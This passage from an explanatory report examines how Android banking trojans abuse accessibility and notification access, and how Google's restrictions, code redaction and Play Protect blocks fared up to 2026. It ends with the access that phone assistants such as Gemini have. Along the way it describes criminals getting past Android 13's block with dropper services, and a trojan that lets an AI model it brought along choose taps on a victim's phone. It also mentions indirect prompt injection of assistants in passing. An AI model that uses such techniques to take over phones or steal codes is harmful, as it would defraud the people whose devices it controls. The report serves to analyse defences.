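Arntz adds that RatHat is harder for some security tools to detect, because it doesn't take the same steps every time. But it depends on an AI company that could refuse the requests or close the account. Neither Arntz nor IT之家 reports how often the model chooses the right button, or how RatHat's results compare with a scripted trojan's.

Some of RatHat's most alarming abilities have little to do with AI. It uses accessibility access to turn on an Android developer tool that lets it run commands outside the normal app sandbox. It can then work out the victim's PIN from where she touches the screen, even if the phone hides the PIN from apps that read what is displayed. It can also reinstall itself after she removes it. Cerberus used accessibility access to collect ordinary app permissions, whereas RatHat uses it to get powers that Android does not offer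 to apps.

RatHat still needs the victim to sideload an app and grant it accessibility access, so Arntz gives the usual advice about both. The model cannot read the screen or tap anything until the victim has done both. A phone assistant that operates apps may work similarly, with a model that reads the screen and chooses the next tap. But RatHat's operators brought their own model and told it what to do, whereas in an indirect prompt injection attack they would have tricked an assistant the victim already used.

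In November, *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described a trojan that uses AI for a smaller task. ArcticRAT lets criminals secretly control a phone and steal banking information, and it uses the chatbot Grok to pick out security codes from stolen messages. Criminals did this without a chatbot for years, since many codes are just six digits in a short text. A model may be better at telling a login code from an order number, or at handling messages in a language the thief can't read, but it can only sort messages the trojan has already stolen.

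## Did restricting who gets these permissions stop the abuse?

The restrictions did not stop the abuse. Banking trojans were still getting accessibility access in 2026, nine years after Google first tried to limit it. Some of the limits did make theft harder. The best evidence comes from Singapore, where malware scams fell by 85% in the year Google began to block the installation of sideloaded apps that request these permissions. But banks and phone companies there were also adding protections at about the same time. Android 17 has a much stricter limit on accessibility access, but it protects only people who switch it on.

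### Google Play's rules of 2017 and 2021

In November 2017, Google emailed developers whose apps used accessibility access, giving them 30 days to explain to users how the access helped people with disabilities or to stop using it. Google might take down apps that did neither. Ali's *Google To Discard Apps That Use Accessibility Services* reproduces the email sent to the developer of a battery-saving app.

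The rule would have affected many legitimate apps. Engadget's *Google pauses crackdown on apps that use accessibility features* (2017) mentions LastPass, which used the access to fill in passwords, and Greenify, which used it to shut down apps that drained the battery. Tasker used it to detect which app the user had open, an ability the Cerberus malware later used to decide when to show a fake login page. Universal Copy's developer expected to have to withdraw the app from the store.

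In December, Google paused the deadline and asked developers to describe "responsible and innovative" uses. Apps with the access no longer had to serve disabled people. According to the email that Android Police (2017) published, apps that used it for other purposes had to tell users why the app needed to observe their actions and what each ability was for.

The blog post *Google Wisely Pauses Move to Impose Accessibility Restrictions* had argued that Google should go further in this direction and judge an app by whether it uses the access honestly, not by whether its users are disabled. That would have been fairer to Tasker. But a store reviewer sees an app before most of its users do, and some of the trojans on Google Play were downloaded only after the review.

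The German technology site heise reports in *Android 17* that Google apparently never carried out its 2017 threat. SRLabs gives the attempt some credit for reducing abuse, but adds that fraudsters turned to luring people into installing apps from outside Google's store, where its rules do not apply. Neither source gives figures.

In 2021, Google tried again to limit which apps could use accessibility access. By then, Android offered other ways to do much of what honest apps had used it for, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. The new rule required developers of apps built for Android 12 to fill in a form and get Google's approval. It was due to start on 15 October, but Google gives the date as 3 November.

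On the form, developers who claim that their app is an accessibility tool have to name the disabilities it serves and send a video of it in use. Approved tools carry a label in their code and don't need the separate consent screen that other apps must show. Developers of other apps have to declare why they need the access and what data they collect, and their video has to show the consent screen. Google refuses the label to automation tools and general assistants, even a voice-activated assistant that happens to help some people who have difficulty using their hands.

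But an app without the label could still have accessibility access. Google wrote on its page, "We are not blocking use of this API". It has since banned unlabelled apps from using the API to plan and carry out actions on their own, which matters mainly for AI assistants. The form probably discouraged careless use more than crime, since a thief can lie on it. Google says it kept more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025, but that number covers every kind of sensitive data, so it is weak evidence of the accessibility rule's effect.

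Android 12 began reminding users that an accessibility service was still on 24 hours after they enabled it, unless it was a labelled tool from a trusted store. Rahman, in *Android 13's New Sideloading Restriction Makes it Harder for Malware* (2026, first published in 2022), points out that this reminder may come too late if the app acts quickly. Cerberus, for example, gave itself more permissions as soon as the victim granted the first.

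### Android 13's block on sideloaded apps

Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version to place extra restrictions on sideloaded apps that asked for this access. If a user downloads an app through her browser, email or a messaging app and then tries to give it accessibility access, she finds the switch greyed out and sees a message that the setting is unavailable for her security. Google calls this feature restricted settings. It also blocks notification access, though early reports such as Android Authority's *Android 13 is getting new sideloading restrictions, but they are good* (2022) mentioned only accessibility access.

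Google meant to exempt apps from any app store, including sideloaded stores such as F-Droid, which distributes open-source apps. Users can also lift the block for a single app after confirming their identity, for example with a PIN or fingerprint. In the version Rahman examined, Android did not tell users they could do this.

The exemption did not always work. Gadgetbridge is an open-source app that connects phones to smartwatches, so it needs notification access for the purpose Google had suggested in 2013. One user reported in *Installed apps cannot access notifications and Accessibility APIs on Android 13+* that Android refused to give it that access when it was installed from F-Droid. Android did allow access for a version from Google Play.

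Criminals found ways around the block. The security company ThreatFabric had predicted this in 2022 but saw only demonstrations until the following year. In November 2023, ThreatFabric's *Bypassing Android 13 Restrictions with SecuriDropper* described a service that put other criminals' malware onto phones despite the block. Its customers used it to spread SpyNote spyware and the banking trojan Ermac, both of which ask for accessibility access. A second service, Zombinder, advertised the same ability for $1,000.

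Kaspersky concluded that the block in Android 13 and 14 would stop only old malware. That may be slightly too harsh, because criminals now had to buy or develop a way around it. But this cost little compared with what they stole. Victims of malware scams in Singapore lost an average of about S$18,000 in 2023, based on police figures in ZDNET's *Singapore struggles with scams as cybercrime cases keep climbing*.

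Google prepared a stricter version of the restriction, and Android Authority's *Android 15 may make it even harder for sideloaded apps* (2024) reported unfinished code for it in April. Android would check a preinstalled list of trusted apps and stores instead of relying on the signs that malware had learned to imitate. In September, Google had apparently still not turned on the stricter version, according to Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (2024).

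Android 15 lengthened the list of restricted permissions. It now covers reading texts, drawing on top of other apps, tracking which apps the user opens, and acting as a device administrator. It also covers the roles of default calling app and default texting app, which Mandrake and FluBot had taken. The restriction on reading texts fills the gap that Google Play's 2019 rule left for sideloaded apps. However, malware that Android mistakes for a store app presumably escapes all of these restrictions.

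Google requires manufacturers to turn restricted settings on by default in Android 15, and to let users lift the block for individual apps. This exception keeps sideloading useful for people who know what they are doing, but a scammer who has persuaded someone to install an app can also try to persuade them to unblock it.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people the block protected. Trojans such as Rokarolla and RemControl, which spread through fake websites, still depended on accessibility access in 2026. Their developers would be unlikely to have built them this way if Android reliably stopped sideloaded apps from getting that access.

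### Blocking the installation

In February 2024, Google began a test in Singapore that used its malware scanner, Play Protect, to block apps at installation. The block applies to apps from a browser, messaging app or file manager that request any of the four permissions listed in SecurityWeek's *Google Announces Enhanced Fraud Protection for Android*: receiving texts, reading texts, notification access and accessibility access. Google tells developers that fraudsters frequently abuse these permissions. The block does not depend on recognising a known trojan, so it can stop a new one, but it can also stop a harmless app.

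By December 2024, Play Protect had blocked 1.6 million installation attempts on 370,000 devices in Singapore, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*. That is an average of more than four attempts per device, so many people evidently tried more than once. The attempts involved 25,000 apps that the police call potentially malicious, so some may have been harmless.

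The number of crimes is better evidence. Malware-enabled scams in Singapore fell from 1,899 in 2023 to 289 in 2024. The amount lost rose from S$34.1 million to S$129.1 million, but about S$125 million of that came from a single cryptocurrency theft, in which the victim had run a malicious script on a laptop. Excluding that theft, losses fell by almost 90%.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Play Protect, because the police credit several measures by the government, banks and phone companies without separating their effects. The large banks had stopped using one-time codes for logins by customers who had set up a digital token, which made stolen codes less useful. Since November 2023, customers had also been able to lock part of their savings against online transfers, and more than 245,000 had done so by the end of 2024.

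The total number of scams in Singapore rose by 10.6% in 2024, so scammers had not lost interest in the country. In 82% of all cases, the victims made the transfers themselves. Some criminals may have found it easier to talk people into paying than to get malware onto their phones. If so, the measures against malware still worked, but they helped the public less.

Malware scams then increased again. From February 2025 to the middle of April, the police received 128 reports of Android malware scams with losses of at least S$2.4 million, according to scam.sg's *News Summary*. That is about twice the monthly rate of 2024, even though the 2024 count also included scams on computers. Singapore Police Force's *Police advisory on the prevalence of malware scams affecting Android users* (2025) describes how the scammers got victims to enter card or bank details on a payment website. When the payment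 failed, the scammers used WhatsApp to send an app that would supposedly fix the problem but gave them access to codes sent by text message. They had persuaded some victims to turn off Play Protect first.

Google has since stopped users from switching off Play Protect during a phone call. This helps if the scammer is on the line, but less if the instructions come by WhatsApp. Cases continued in 2026. *Singapore Android users lose over US$53,000 in less than 3 months* (Chen, 2026) reports that police counted at least eight between 1 April and 18 June in a single type of scam aimed at older people, and that victims lost at least S$69,000.

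Google extended the block to 185 markets. In *Keeping Google Play & Android app ecosystems safe in 2025*, Google says the block covered more than 2.8 billion devices and stopped 266 million risky installation attempts that year. As in Singapore, there were far more attempts than people involved, and Google does not report how much malware got through.

Criminals seem to have adapted. ThaiCERT's *Android Droppers Evolve Beyond Banking Trojans to Spread SMS Stealers and Spyware* (2025) reports ThreatFabric's finding that the apps criminals use to install banking trojans now also deliver much simpler malware, including programs that only steal texts. Thailand and Singapore were among the countries affected. One plausible reason is that Play Protect had made even simple malware difficult to install directly. If so, Play Protect's blocking works well enough that criminals find it worth evading.

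Play Protect also has a feature, live threat detection, for malware already on the phone. Google announced it in May 2024. It uses an on-device AI model to examine how apps use sensitive permissions and interact with other apps, according to SecurityWeek's *Android 15 Brings Improved Fraud and Malware Protections*. This is close to what the critic of the 2017 rule wanted, because it is based on how apps behave.

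Liderman (2026), who works on Android security at Google, describes newer versions of the feature in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*. They can warn the user about an app that forwards her texts to another number, or one that uses accessibility access to keep invisible content on her screen and trick her into tapping something. On Android 17, the feature also looks for apps that hide their icon and later start up in the background. Google can send phones new rules as malware changes. Liderman announced these rules for some devices in the second half of 2026.

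Google has published large numbers for Play Protect as a whole, but Liderman gives none for live threat detection, so its effect on theft is unknown. Live threat detection also has to catch a trojan before it turns Play Protect off, which most of the samples in the DVa study could do.

### Advanced Protection in Android 17

Android 16 introduced Advanced Protection, a single switch that turns on many of the phone's strongest security features. In Android 17, it also withdraws accessibility access from every app without the accessibility-tool label. The label used to exempt developers from showing a consent screen, but now an app needs it to have accessibility access when Advanced Protection is on.

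Android Authority tried the restriction in a test version of Android 17 in March 2026, using dynamicSpot, an app that shows pop-ups like those on an iPhone. *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reports that the phone revoked the access from apps that already had it and prevented the user from granting it again. On a phone with Android 16, dynamicSpot still worked with Advanced Protection on.

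Google's Liderman announced the restriction in May, and it reached the final release. In October, The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) described it as part of Android 17.

This is a far stronger limit than restricted settings for someone who has switched it on. It covers apps from Google Play as well as sideloaded ones, so malware gains nothing by passing for a store app. It also doesn't rely on the user to read a warning while a scammer is pressing her to ignore it. However, someone still has to check that an app with the label deserves it.

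Liderman describes the new restriction as applying only to accessibility access, not notification access. The fake BtcTurk apps of 2019 stole codes through notifications, without needing to read the screen.

The larger weakness is that people have to turn Advanced Protection on. *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (Lee, 2026) presents it as a defence against sophisticated threats. The feature includes tools for investigating a suspected break-in, which Google developed with Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders. A journalist who fears spyware has an obvious reason to use it, but someone about to install a fake television app has probably never heard of it. Google planned to let employers turn it on for the phones they manage, which would protect people who would not have looked for it themselves.

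Users can also turn Advanced Protection off, and in the test version that heise tried, they could do so from the same window where they ran into the restriction. Since December 2026, users have also been able to pause it for three hours, after which it comes back on automatically (Keverenge, 2026, *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it*). Pausing it is safer than turning it off and forgetting about it. But if the pause also restores accessibility access, a trojan that can make a transfer by itself would have plenty of time to do so.

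### Developer verification

Google's newest measure requires developers to prove their identity to Google and register their apps, even if they distribute them outside Google Play. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, the aim is to stop criminals from releasing harmful apps anonymously. If Google removes a trojan, its developer can return the next day under another name. Anubis, for example, kept reappearing on Google Play.

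The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. They apply to Google-certified phones running Android 7 or later, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). So far they cover participating app stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a worldwide rollout will begin in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and will reach all other sources over several months.

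People will still be able to install unregistered apps, but not quickly. According to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the user has to change a setting meant for developers, confirm that nobody is pressuring her, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. She can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The wait could help more than another warning. The Singapore scammers offered their app as a fix for a payment that had just failed, and a victim who has to wait until the next day has time to call her bank or tell someone. But the wait applies only to unregistered apps, so a criminal who registers under a false or borrowed identity could avoid it until Google finds out. Google already verified developers on Google Play in 2025, and it still banned more than 80,000 accounts there that year for trying to publish harmful apps.

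There is no good evidence yet of the effect on malware. Google says registered apps make up more than 99% of installs. This suggests that few people will notice the change, but it doesn't show whether malware will decline, because even a very damaging trojan accounts for a tiny share of all installs.

Developers who maintain open-source apps have to register with Google, even if they have no other dealings with it. Students and hobbyists can get an account without showing government identification, but can then share their apps with no more than 50 devices.

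### Disabled users and everyone else

In December 2021, SRLabs knew of no change to Android that would prevent this abuse and still leave the access usable for disabled people. But most people do not use accessibility features, so SRLabs thought Android could at least make them much harder to turn on. It proposed the double confirmation and wanted Google to scan every app that asked for the access, wherever the app came from. Google has since taken steps similar to both, but the abuse has continued, as SRLabs expected. Users now have to confirm their identity to lift Android 13's block, and Play Protect now prevents the installation of many of the apps SRLabs wanted scanned. Disabled people can still get a screen reader from Google Play.

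Advanced Protection is the best argument that SRLabs was too pessimistic. When it is on, a blind person can still use a labelled screen reader, but a trojan without the label cannot get accessibility access. Google achieved this by deciding which apps count as screen readers, without weakening the screen readers themselves.

Other users bear most of the burden. A person who relies on Tasker to automate her phone has to choose between Tasker's accessibility features and Advanced Protection. According to heise, password managers such as Bitwarden use the access to find login fields, so they may lose functions too. That could make people less safe in another way if, for example, they went back to short passwords they could remember.

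Some disabled people could also lose features they need, because Google's label depends on an app's main purpose rather than who needs it. Someone who can't hold a phone may rely on a general-purpose voice assistant. If that assistant works through accessibility access, Advanced Protection blocks that access.

Google has avoided imposing these losses by leaving Advanced Protection off by default. Its 2017 rule would have applied to every app in its store, and it drew objections within weeks. SRLabs' judgement still holds for people who have not turned on Advanced Protection. Any app that gets past the earlier checks can ask for the access, and the user can grant it.

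## Did hiding one-time codes from apps work?

Hiding one-time codes worked against apps that read notifications. On phones with Android 15 or later, most apps with notification access get a placeholder instead of the code. A trojan with accessibility access can still read the code from the screen, because it has to be visible there for the user. Google gave no figures for code theft when it announced the change, so it is hard to tell how much theft the change has prevented.

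The earlier limits were meant to keep malicious apps from getting the permission, and they failed whenever a user trusted the wrong app. Redaction can still help then, because Android withholds the text most worth stealing even though the app keeps its notification access. The first sign came in February 2024, when Android Authority's *Android 15 could protect your most sensitive notifications from scammers* (2024) reported that a test version of Android 14 contained a new permission, which apps would need to receive sensitive notifications in full. Google confirmed the plan that May in *I/O 2024* (2024), which describes codes in notifications as "a common attack vector for fraud and spyware".

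### How redaction works

Suppose a bank texts a customer a code, and her messaging app posts a notification containing it. Android System Intelligence, an app that comes with the phone, checks the notification before any app with notification access receives it. If it finds a code, Android marks the notification as sensitive and sends the full text only to trusted apps, such as the one for her watch, which then shows the code. A trojan posing as a photo editor isn't trusted, so it receives only the words "sensitive notification content hidden". The customer still sees the full notification on her phone.

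Rahman explained this process soon after Android 15 came out, in an article that Creative Collaboration reposted as *Android 15 has a new trick to protect your two-factor codes* (2024). He gave the same app notification access on Android 14 and Android 15, and it could read codes only on Android 14.

The Android code change *Restrict sensitive notifications from untrusted listeners*, available in a public copy from OmniROM, hides the text of sensitive notifications from untrusted apps. It also replaces the title with the name of the app that posted the notification, blanks out the sender's name and changes the button labels. Android makes the same changes when an app requests notifications that arrived earlier, so a trojan can't avoid them by waiting.

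*Hidden Sensitive Notification Content?*, by the developer of the notification-processing app One Notify, reports that Android hid codes in notifications from the chat apps QQ and WeChat as well as in those for text messages. The fake BtcTurk apps of 2019 looked for codes in both email and text notifications, and redaction should hide the codes in both if Android recognises them.

But an untrusted app still learns that a notification has arrived, and nothing in the source-code change stops it from dismissing the notification. A trojan could therefore still keep a customer from noticing a login code she hadn't asked for, and it can still read her ordinary messages. FlixOnline, which answered WhatsApp messages with a link to a fake Netflix site, didn't need codes, so redaction would have done little against it.

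### Recognising a code

Android has to guess which notifications contain a one-time password (OTP), and it has made mistakes. Because messages also contain other numbers, such as prices and dates, the detector in Android's public source code looks for a context word that suggests the number is an OTP. At first this word could be anywhere in the message. Android Open Source Project's *Refine relationship between context word and possible OTP* requires it to be within 50 characters of the number, and in the same sentence or the one before. The change also removes "confirm" and "confirmation" from the list of context words, because many confirmation numbers, such as those for hotel bookings, have nothing to do with logging in.

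Such mistakes affected AutoResponder, an app that answers chat messages automatically. *Sensitive notification content hidden from AutoResponder since Android 15 (fixable)*, by the app's developer, Tim Kosmala (2025), lists three kinds of message that Android may hide from the app: those that contain a series of digits, those from unknown contacts, and any that follow a hidden message until the user marks them as read. Kosmala's *Android 15+* explains that unknown contacts are affected because the chat's name is their phone number. A shop that uses AutoResponder to greet new customers could therefore fail to answer their first messages.

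The detector could probably miss real codes too. A later Android Open Source Project change, *Search BigTextStyle fields for OTP codes*, made it search the longer text that some notifications show when expanded. Before that, it may have missed a code further down in an email preview.

An AI model might detect codes better than a list of words. Myren's *Remove TYPE_OTP_CODE API*, however, withdrew a way for developers to detect codes with Android's text classifier because the model did not perform well enough. A later change, Android Open Source Project's *Reduce number of fields sent for TextClassification*, refers to using a text classifier to find codes, with a switch that lets Google turn the feature on or off. None of these changes comes with an error rate.

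### Apps that still get the codes

Android trusts apps that the phone's manufacturer has signed and apps that hold certain roles. Only preinstalled apps can take most of these roles, but Rahman found three exceptions: companion apps for watches, companion apps for smart glasses, and the default launcher, which provides the home screen. The code OmniROM published also trusts any app the user has linked to a companion device. Myren's *Add "contains otp" sms column* adds apps with special privileges from the user's phone company to the trusted group.

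The exemption for watches keeps a common and useful feature working, but it depends on the user's judgement. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Companion device profiles*, an app gets the watch role, along with the role's other permissions, when the user accepts a single prompt. The app is supposed to manage a real watch, so a trojan would need a more specific disguise than a photo editor, but the user would still have to decide whether the app was genuine.

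The exemption may not have worked for every watch. droidwinom's *How to Disable Sensitive Notification on Android 15*, a troubleshooting page, reports problems with several smartwatches, including Garmin's, but doesn't give the number of people affected.

### Phone Link and other casualties

Microsoft's Phone Link uses notification access to show an Android phone's notifications on a Windows computer, so a user can read a login code there without picking up the phone. After Android 15 came out, Phone Link began warning users that it could no longer show notifications with sensitive details. Android Authority's *Android 15 is preventing Windows Phone Link from showing certain notifications* (December 2024) reported that it apparently still showed them for Samsung phones running version 6.1.1 or later of Samsung's software.

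Microsoft had a fix by April 2025, but it worked only on phones that came with Link to Windows, the Android half of Phone Link. Android Authority's *Android 15 blocked Phone Link from mirroring sensitive notifications* (2025) names the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and the Xiaomi 15 Ultra as examples. On these phones, the user can approve a request that makes Link to Windows a trusted companion app for computers, a role Android reserves for preinstalled apps. Someone who installs Link to Windows on a phone that didn't come with it sees the placeholder in place of the sensitive text, even though the app comes from the same company and does the same job.

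KDE Connect, an open-source program that also links phones to computers, had the same problem. Its developer, Redman, noted in *Add RECEIVE_SENSITIVE_NOTIFICATIONS permission* that the role for computer companions would suit the program, but that Android requires apps with that role to be part of the phone's system software. Microsoft can ask manufacturers to preinstall its app, but a volunteer project has little chance of getting that. The rule keeps trojans out, since their makers would also have to persuade a manufacturer. But because access to the codes depends on how an app reached the phone, legitimate apps lose it along with malicious ones.

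According to Rahman, Google hadn't documented the change when Android 15 came out, so developers had to work out why their apps had stopped working. Some then told users how to restore the old behaviour. One way is to turn off the feature that suggests replies and actions in notifications, because the same system detects the codes. Rahman advised against this. A user who turns the feature off because the suggestions annoy her may not realise that this also exposes her login codes to every app with notification access.

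### Codes on the lock screen

Android 16 extended redaction to the lock screen, which protects the user from a person holding her phone rather than from an app. Without this redaction, a thief who can't unlock the phone may still be able to request a login code for one of her accounts and read it when the notification appears.

The first test version of Android 16 hid these codes on the lock screen even if the user had chosen to show sensitive notifications there. The finished feature hides them only in "higher risk scenarios", according to Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025). An update to Android Authority's *Android 16 automatically hides some sensitive notifications from the lock screen* (2024) includes an example from Google, a phone that is not on Wi-Fi and has not been unlocked recently.

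Myren's code change, *Add secure settings to disable parts of the OTP filtering logic*, gives the exact conditions. Android hides the code only if the phone had already been locked for ten minutes when the notification arrived. It shows the code if the phone is on Wi-Fi, or has connected to Wi-Fi since the code arrived. Google presumably reasoned that a phone on Wi-Fi is probably at home or at work, and that a phone locked a minute ago is probably still with its owner. These conditions let most people read a code without unlocking the phone, but they also leave codes visible if someone takes a phone soon after its owner has locked it, or takes it from a desk in an office with Wi-Fi.

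### The three-hour delay for texts

Android 15 hid one-time codes in notifications but not in the text messages themselves. In reply to Korth's (2024) report, *kdeconnect android 1.32.7 cannot receive OTP notifications after upgrading to Android 15*, Redman said that KDE Connect's text-message feature should still show the codes because it doesn't use notifications. Malware with permission to read texts could get the codes the same way.

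Android 17, released in 2026, makes most apps with this permission wait three hours before they can read a text containing a one-time code. Until then, Android doesn't tell them that the text has arrived and leaves it out when they search the user's messages. The code has normally expired by the time they can read it. Apps that back up texts or sort them into folders still work, but they handle these texts later. Liderman says the aim is to protect codes from malicious apps while the codes are still active.

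How much the delay protects a code depends on the format of the text. Before Android 17, Android already delayed texts in the SMS Retriever format, which identifies the app that should receive the code, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*. Android 17 also delays texts in the WebOTP format, which names a website, and only an app that Android has verified as belonging to that website can read the code at once. For apps that target Android 17, the delay also covers codes in ordinary texts, according to a separate edition of *Behavior changes*.

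| Format of the text | Apps that have to wait three hours on Android 17 |
|---|---|
| SMS Retriever | Most apps other than the one the text is for |
| WebOTP | Most apps that don't belong to the named website |
| Ordinary text containing a code | Most apps that target Android 17 or higher |

The condition for ordinary texts is a considerable weakness. Developers choose which version of Android their apps target, so malware that targets an older version presumably still gets these codes immediately, even on a phone with Android 17. Google often introduces changes this way to give honest developers time to update. Meanwhile, a bank can give customers the stronger protection by sending codes in one of the other two formats.

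Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* lists default texting apps, digital assistants and companion apps as exempt from the delay. A default texting app has to show texts when they arrive, but malware such as Mandrake has taken over that role. The delay's effectiveness therefore depends on the restricted settings that now protect the role.

### Codes on the screen

Malware with accessibility access can read codes despite redaction and the delay, because both leave the code visible to the user. Trojans such as Cerberus can also use it to read codes from authenticator apps, which neither measure covers. Banking trojans still steal login codes, and in 2026 Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* described many of them as "little more than accessibility API wrappers with criminal intent".

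Android 15 hides codes and login details from people watching a shared screen. This helps when a scammer posing as bank staff persuades someone to share her screen during a call. In *Add sensitive content protection during screen share*, mrulhania describes how Android blocks a whole window from being shared while it contains something sensitive. Android can recognise such content itself, or the app's developer can mark it. But a trojan such as RemControl can use accessibility access to send its operator the text and buttons on the screen, without sharing a picture of it.

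App developers can protect their own screens against this. *Enhancing Android security*, a December 2025 post from Android Developers, recommends a setting called accessibilityDataSensitive for login pages, payment pages and anything that shows personal or financial data. An app with accessibility access can't read or tap a button or piece of text marked this way unless the app has declared itself an accessibility tool, so a blind customer's screen reader still works. The post presents the setting as a new defence in Android 16, although Android has had a similar option since Android 14.

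On a bank's payment page, this could also stop a trojan that already has the customer's password and code from pressing the button that confirms the transfer. Google quotes an engineer at the financial app Revolut, which had written its own protection against this kind of malware and was gradually replacing it with Google's.

A bank can mark only its own screens, though. If it sends codes by text, they appear in a notification and in the customer's messaging app, where the bank's setting has no effect. Authenticator developers have to use the setting themselves, and few leading authenticators hid their codes when Xu and colleagues tested them. That may have improved, because Android 16 also automatically hides any content that developers had already protected against tapjacking, in which an app covers part of the screen to trick the user into tapping something.

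The setting also relies on apps to declare honestly whether they are accessibility tools. Google says its store rejects apps that make a false declaration and Play Protect blocks them on users' phones. A sideloaded trojan doesn't go through the store, so only the Play Protect check applies, and RemControl disables Play Protect before installing its main component.

### Whether thieves get fewer codes

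Redaction broke many legitimate apps, which is the best evidence that it works. Phone Link, KDE Connect and AutoResponder all had the user's permission to read notifications, and Android still withheld the codes. It should also withhold them from a trojan that relies on the same permission. But criminals can switch to another method, so this evidence doesn't show how many people avoided losing money.

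Neither Google's 2024 announcement nor Liderman's in 2026 gives a number of stolen codes to compare with later years. Singapore's figures also show little about whether redaction worked. Android 15 reached its first users only in October 2024, so redaction can explain little of that year's fall in malware scams. When the police described new cases in 2025, they did not say which versions of Android the victims had.

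Rokarolla asked for permission to read texts and handle notifications in 2026, which suggests that criminals still find the access worthwhile. They may want it for phones with older versions of Android, or to hide a bank's warnings from the customer. Comparing account thefts on Android 14 and Android 15 phones in the same country would be more informative, provided the comparison allowed for differences between people with old and new phones. Probably only banks and Google have the data to do this.

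## How much of this access do phone assistants have, and which old limits bind them?

Google's assistant, Gemini, can have much of the access that banking trojans try to get. It reads and answers notifications through the ordinary permission. On some phones it can also operate other apps, through a channel that Android reserves for preinstalled assistants. A third-party agent (a phone assistant made by neither Google nor the phone's manufacturer) cannot use that channel, so it needs accessibility access to tap and type in other apps, as a trojan does. The limits Google built against malware therefore mostly restrict third-party agents and hardly affect Gemini.

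### Gemini's notification access

Someone who is cooking can ask Gemini whether she has any new messages, listen to the one from her mother, and tell it to reply that Sunday is fine. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* describes this feature, which Google has been releasing gradually. Gemini summarises long messages unless the user asks for the full text. If asked, it can also compose a reply itself, such as a polite refusal. It can't read voice, image or video messages.

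Gemini can read and answer notifications only if the user gives the Google app notification access. Gemini otherwise still works without it. The page in Settings lists the app as "Google", so someone checking what Gemini can read may look for the wrong name. EFF directs people who want to keep Gemini away from their notifications to the same setting.

Google's instructions cover only reading and answering messages. But the permission is the same notification access that trojans request, so it also lets the Google app dismiss notifications and press other buttons in them.

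Gemini can even do this while the phone is locked, if the user has changed three settings to let it work without unlocking, let it make calls and send messages without unlocking, and show sensitive notifications on the lock screen. Someone who picks up her phone may then be able to hear her messages and answer them in her name.

The Google app can request far more than notification access. Bayton's *com.google.android.googlequicksearchbox*, an inventory entry compiled from people's phones, lists 161 permissions for the largest version recorded. They include reading and sending texts, making and answering calls, and drawing on top of other apps. The list doesn't show which permissions any particular user has granted.

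Android is stricter with some of its other AI features. The Android Open Source Project's *Android roles* sets conditions for the preinstalled service that suggests replies to notifications. That service can't have the internet permission, and it can share data with an app only when the user takes a direct action, such as pressing a button. The role of default assistant has no such conditions, and the Google app does have the internet permission. An assistant needs that permission to look up almost anything, but it also makes it possible to send the text of a notification off the phone.

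### App Functions

Android's App Functions let developers offer specific tasks in their apps to assistants. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the examples "send a message", "create a note" and "schedule a meeting". When the user asks for one of these, the assistant calls the function directly instead of navigating the app's screen. It can use only the functions the developer has written, so a bank could let assistants look up a balance but not make a payment.

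According to 9to5Google's *Google details MCP-like ‘AppFunctions’ that let Gemini use Android apps*, App Functions came with Android 16, but Google didn't fully explain them until it announced that Gemini could operate apps. They were in early beta at the time. In June 2026, Bayton, writing for companies that manage employees' phones, described them as still evolving. An employer can turn them off, and assistants can't use them to reach data in a work profile.

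Developers can also bypass the phone's apps by connecting an assistant to their own servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* recommends this for developers who also want to reach people on other platforms.

### Computer Control

Many apps offer no App Functions. For these, Google built screen automation, which lets an assistant operate an app by imitating a user's taps and typing. InfoQ (2026) describes it as a fallback that requires no work from the app's developer. A part of Android called Computer Control makes it possible.

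Suppose a user asks Gemini to reorder her last coffee. Google's *Android Computer Control* explains what happens next:

1. Gemini asks Android for a session and names the apps it wants to use, up to six.
2. If Gemini hasn't used the coffee app this way before, Android asks the user for permission.
3. Android opens the app on a virtual display, separate from the screen she is looking at.
4. Gemini takes a screenshot, decides what to do, and sends a tap, a swipe or some text. It repeats this until the order is ready.
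5. Gemini hands the app over to the user if she needs to confirm something. She can also take over whenever she likes.

RatHat, the trojan that uses an AI model to decide where to tap, controls the victim's phone in much the same way as Computer Control. But RatHat relies on accessibility access, which any app can request, while Computer Control requires a permission that Android gives only to preinstalled assistants. Trojans have usually taken control of phones after a scammer persuaded the victim to grant access to a newly downloaded app, and that isn't possible with this permission.

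Computer Control also lets an assistant reach less of the phone than accessibility access lets a trojan reach. It covers only the apps in the session, and Android runs one session at a time. But within those apps, the assistant can do most of what the user can. If she is logged in to the coffee app and has saved her card there, Gemini is working with her account and card.

The app's developer does not have to agree to any of this. Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" with App Functions, but with Computer Control the preinstalled assistant is in control. An assistant's maker can limit which apps it operates, as Google has with Gemini.

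So far, few people can use the feature. In June 2026, Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* listed three Pixel 10 models and the Samsung Galaxy S26 series. Users had to be adults in the United States or South Korea, and Gemini worked only in English and in selected apps, for tasks such as booking rides and ordering food or groceries. In February, Google had said on the Android Developers Blog that it wanted to reach more users and manufacturers with Android 17. In August, its overview for developers still called Computer Control "upcoming".

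### Third-party agents

Google's documentation describes Computer Control as open to any assistant that a manufacturer preinstalls, but the European Commission found that in practice Google reserved it for its own services, such as Gemini. The Commission's July 2026 order requires Google to open Computer Control and App Functions to rivals by August 2027.

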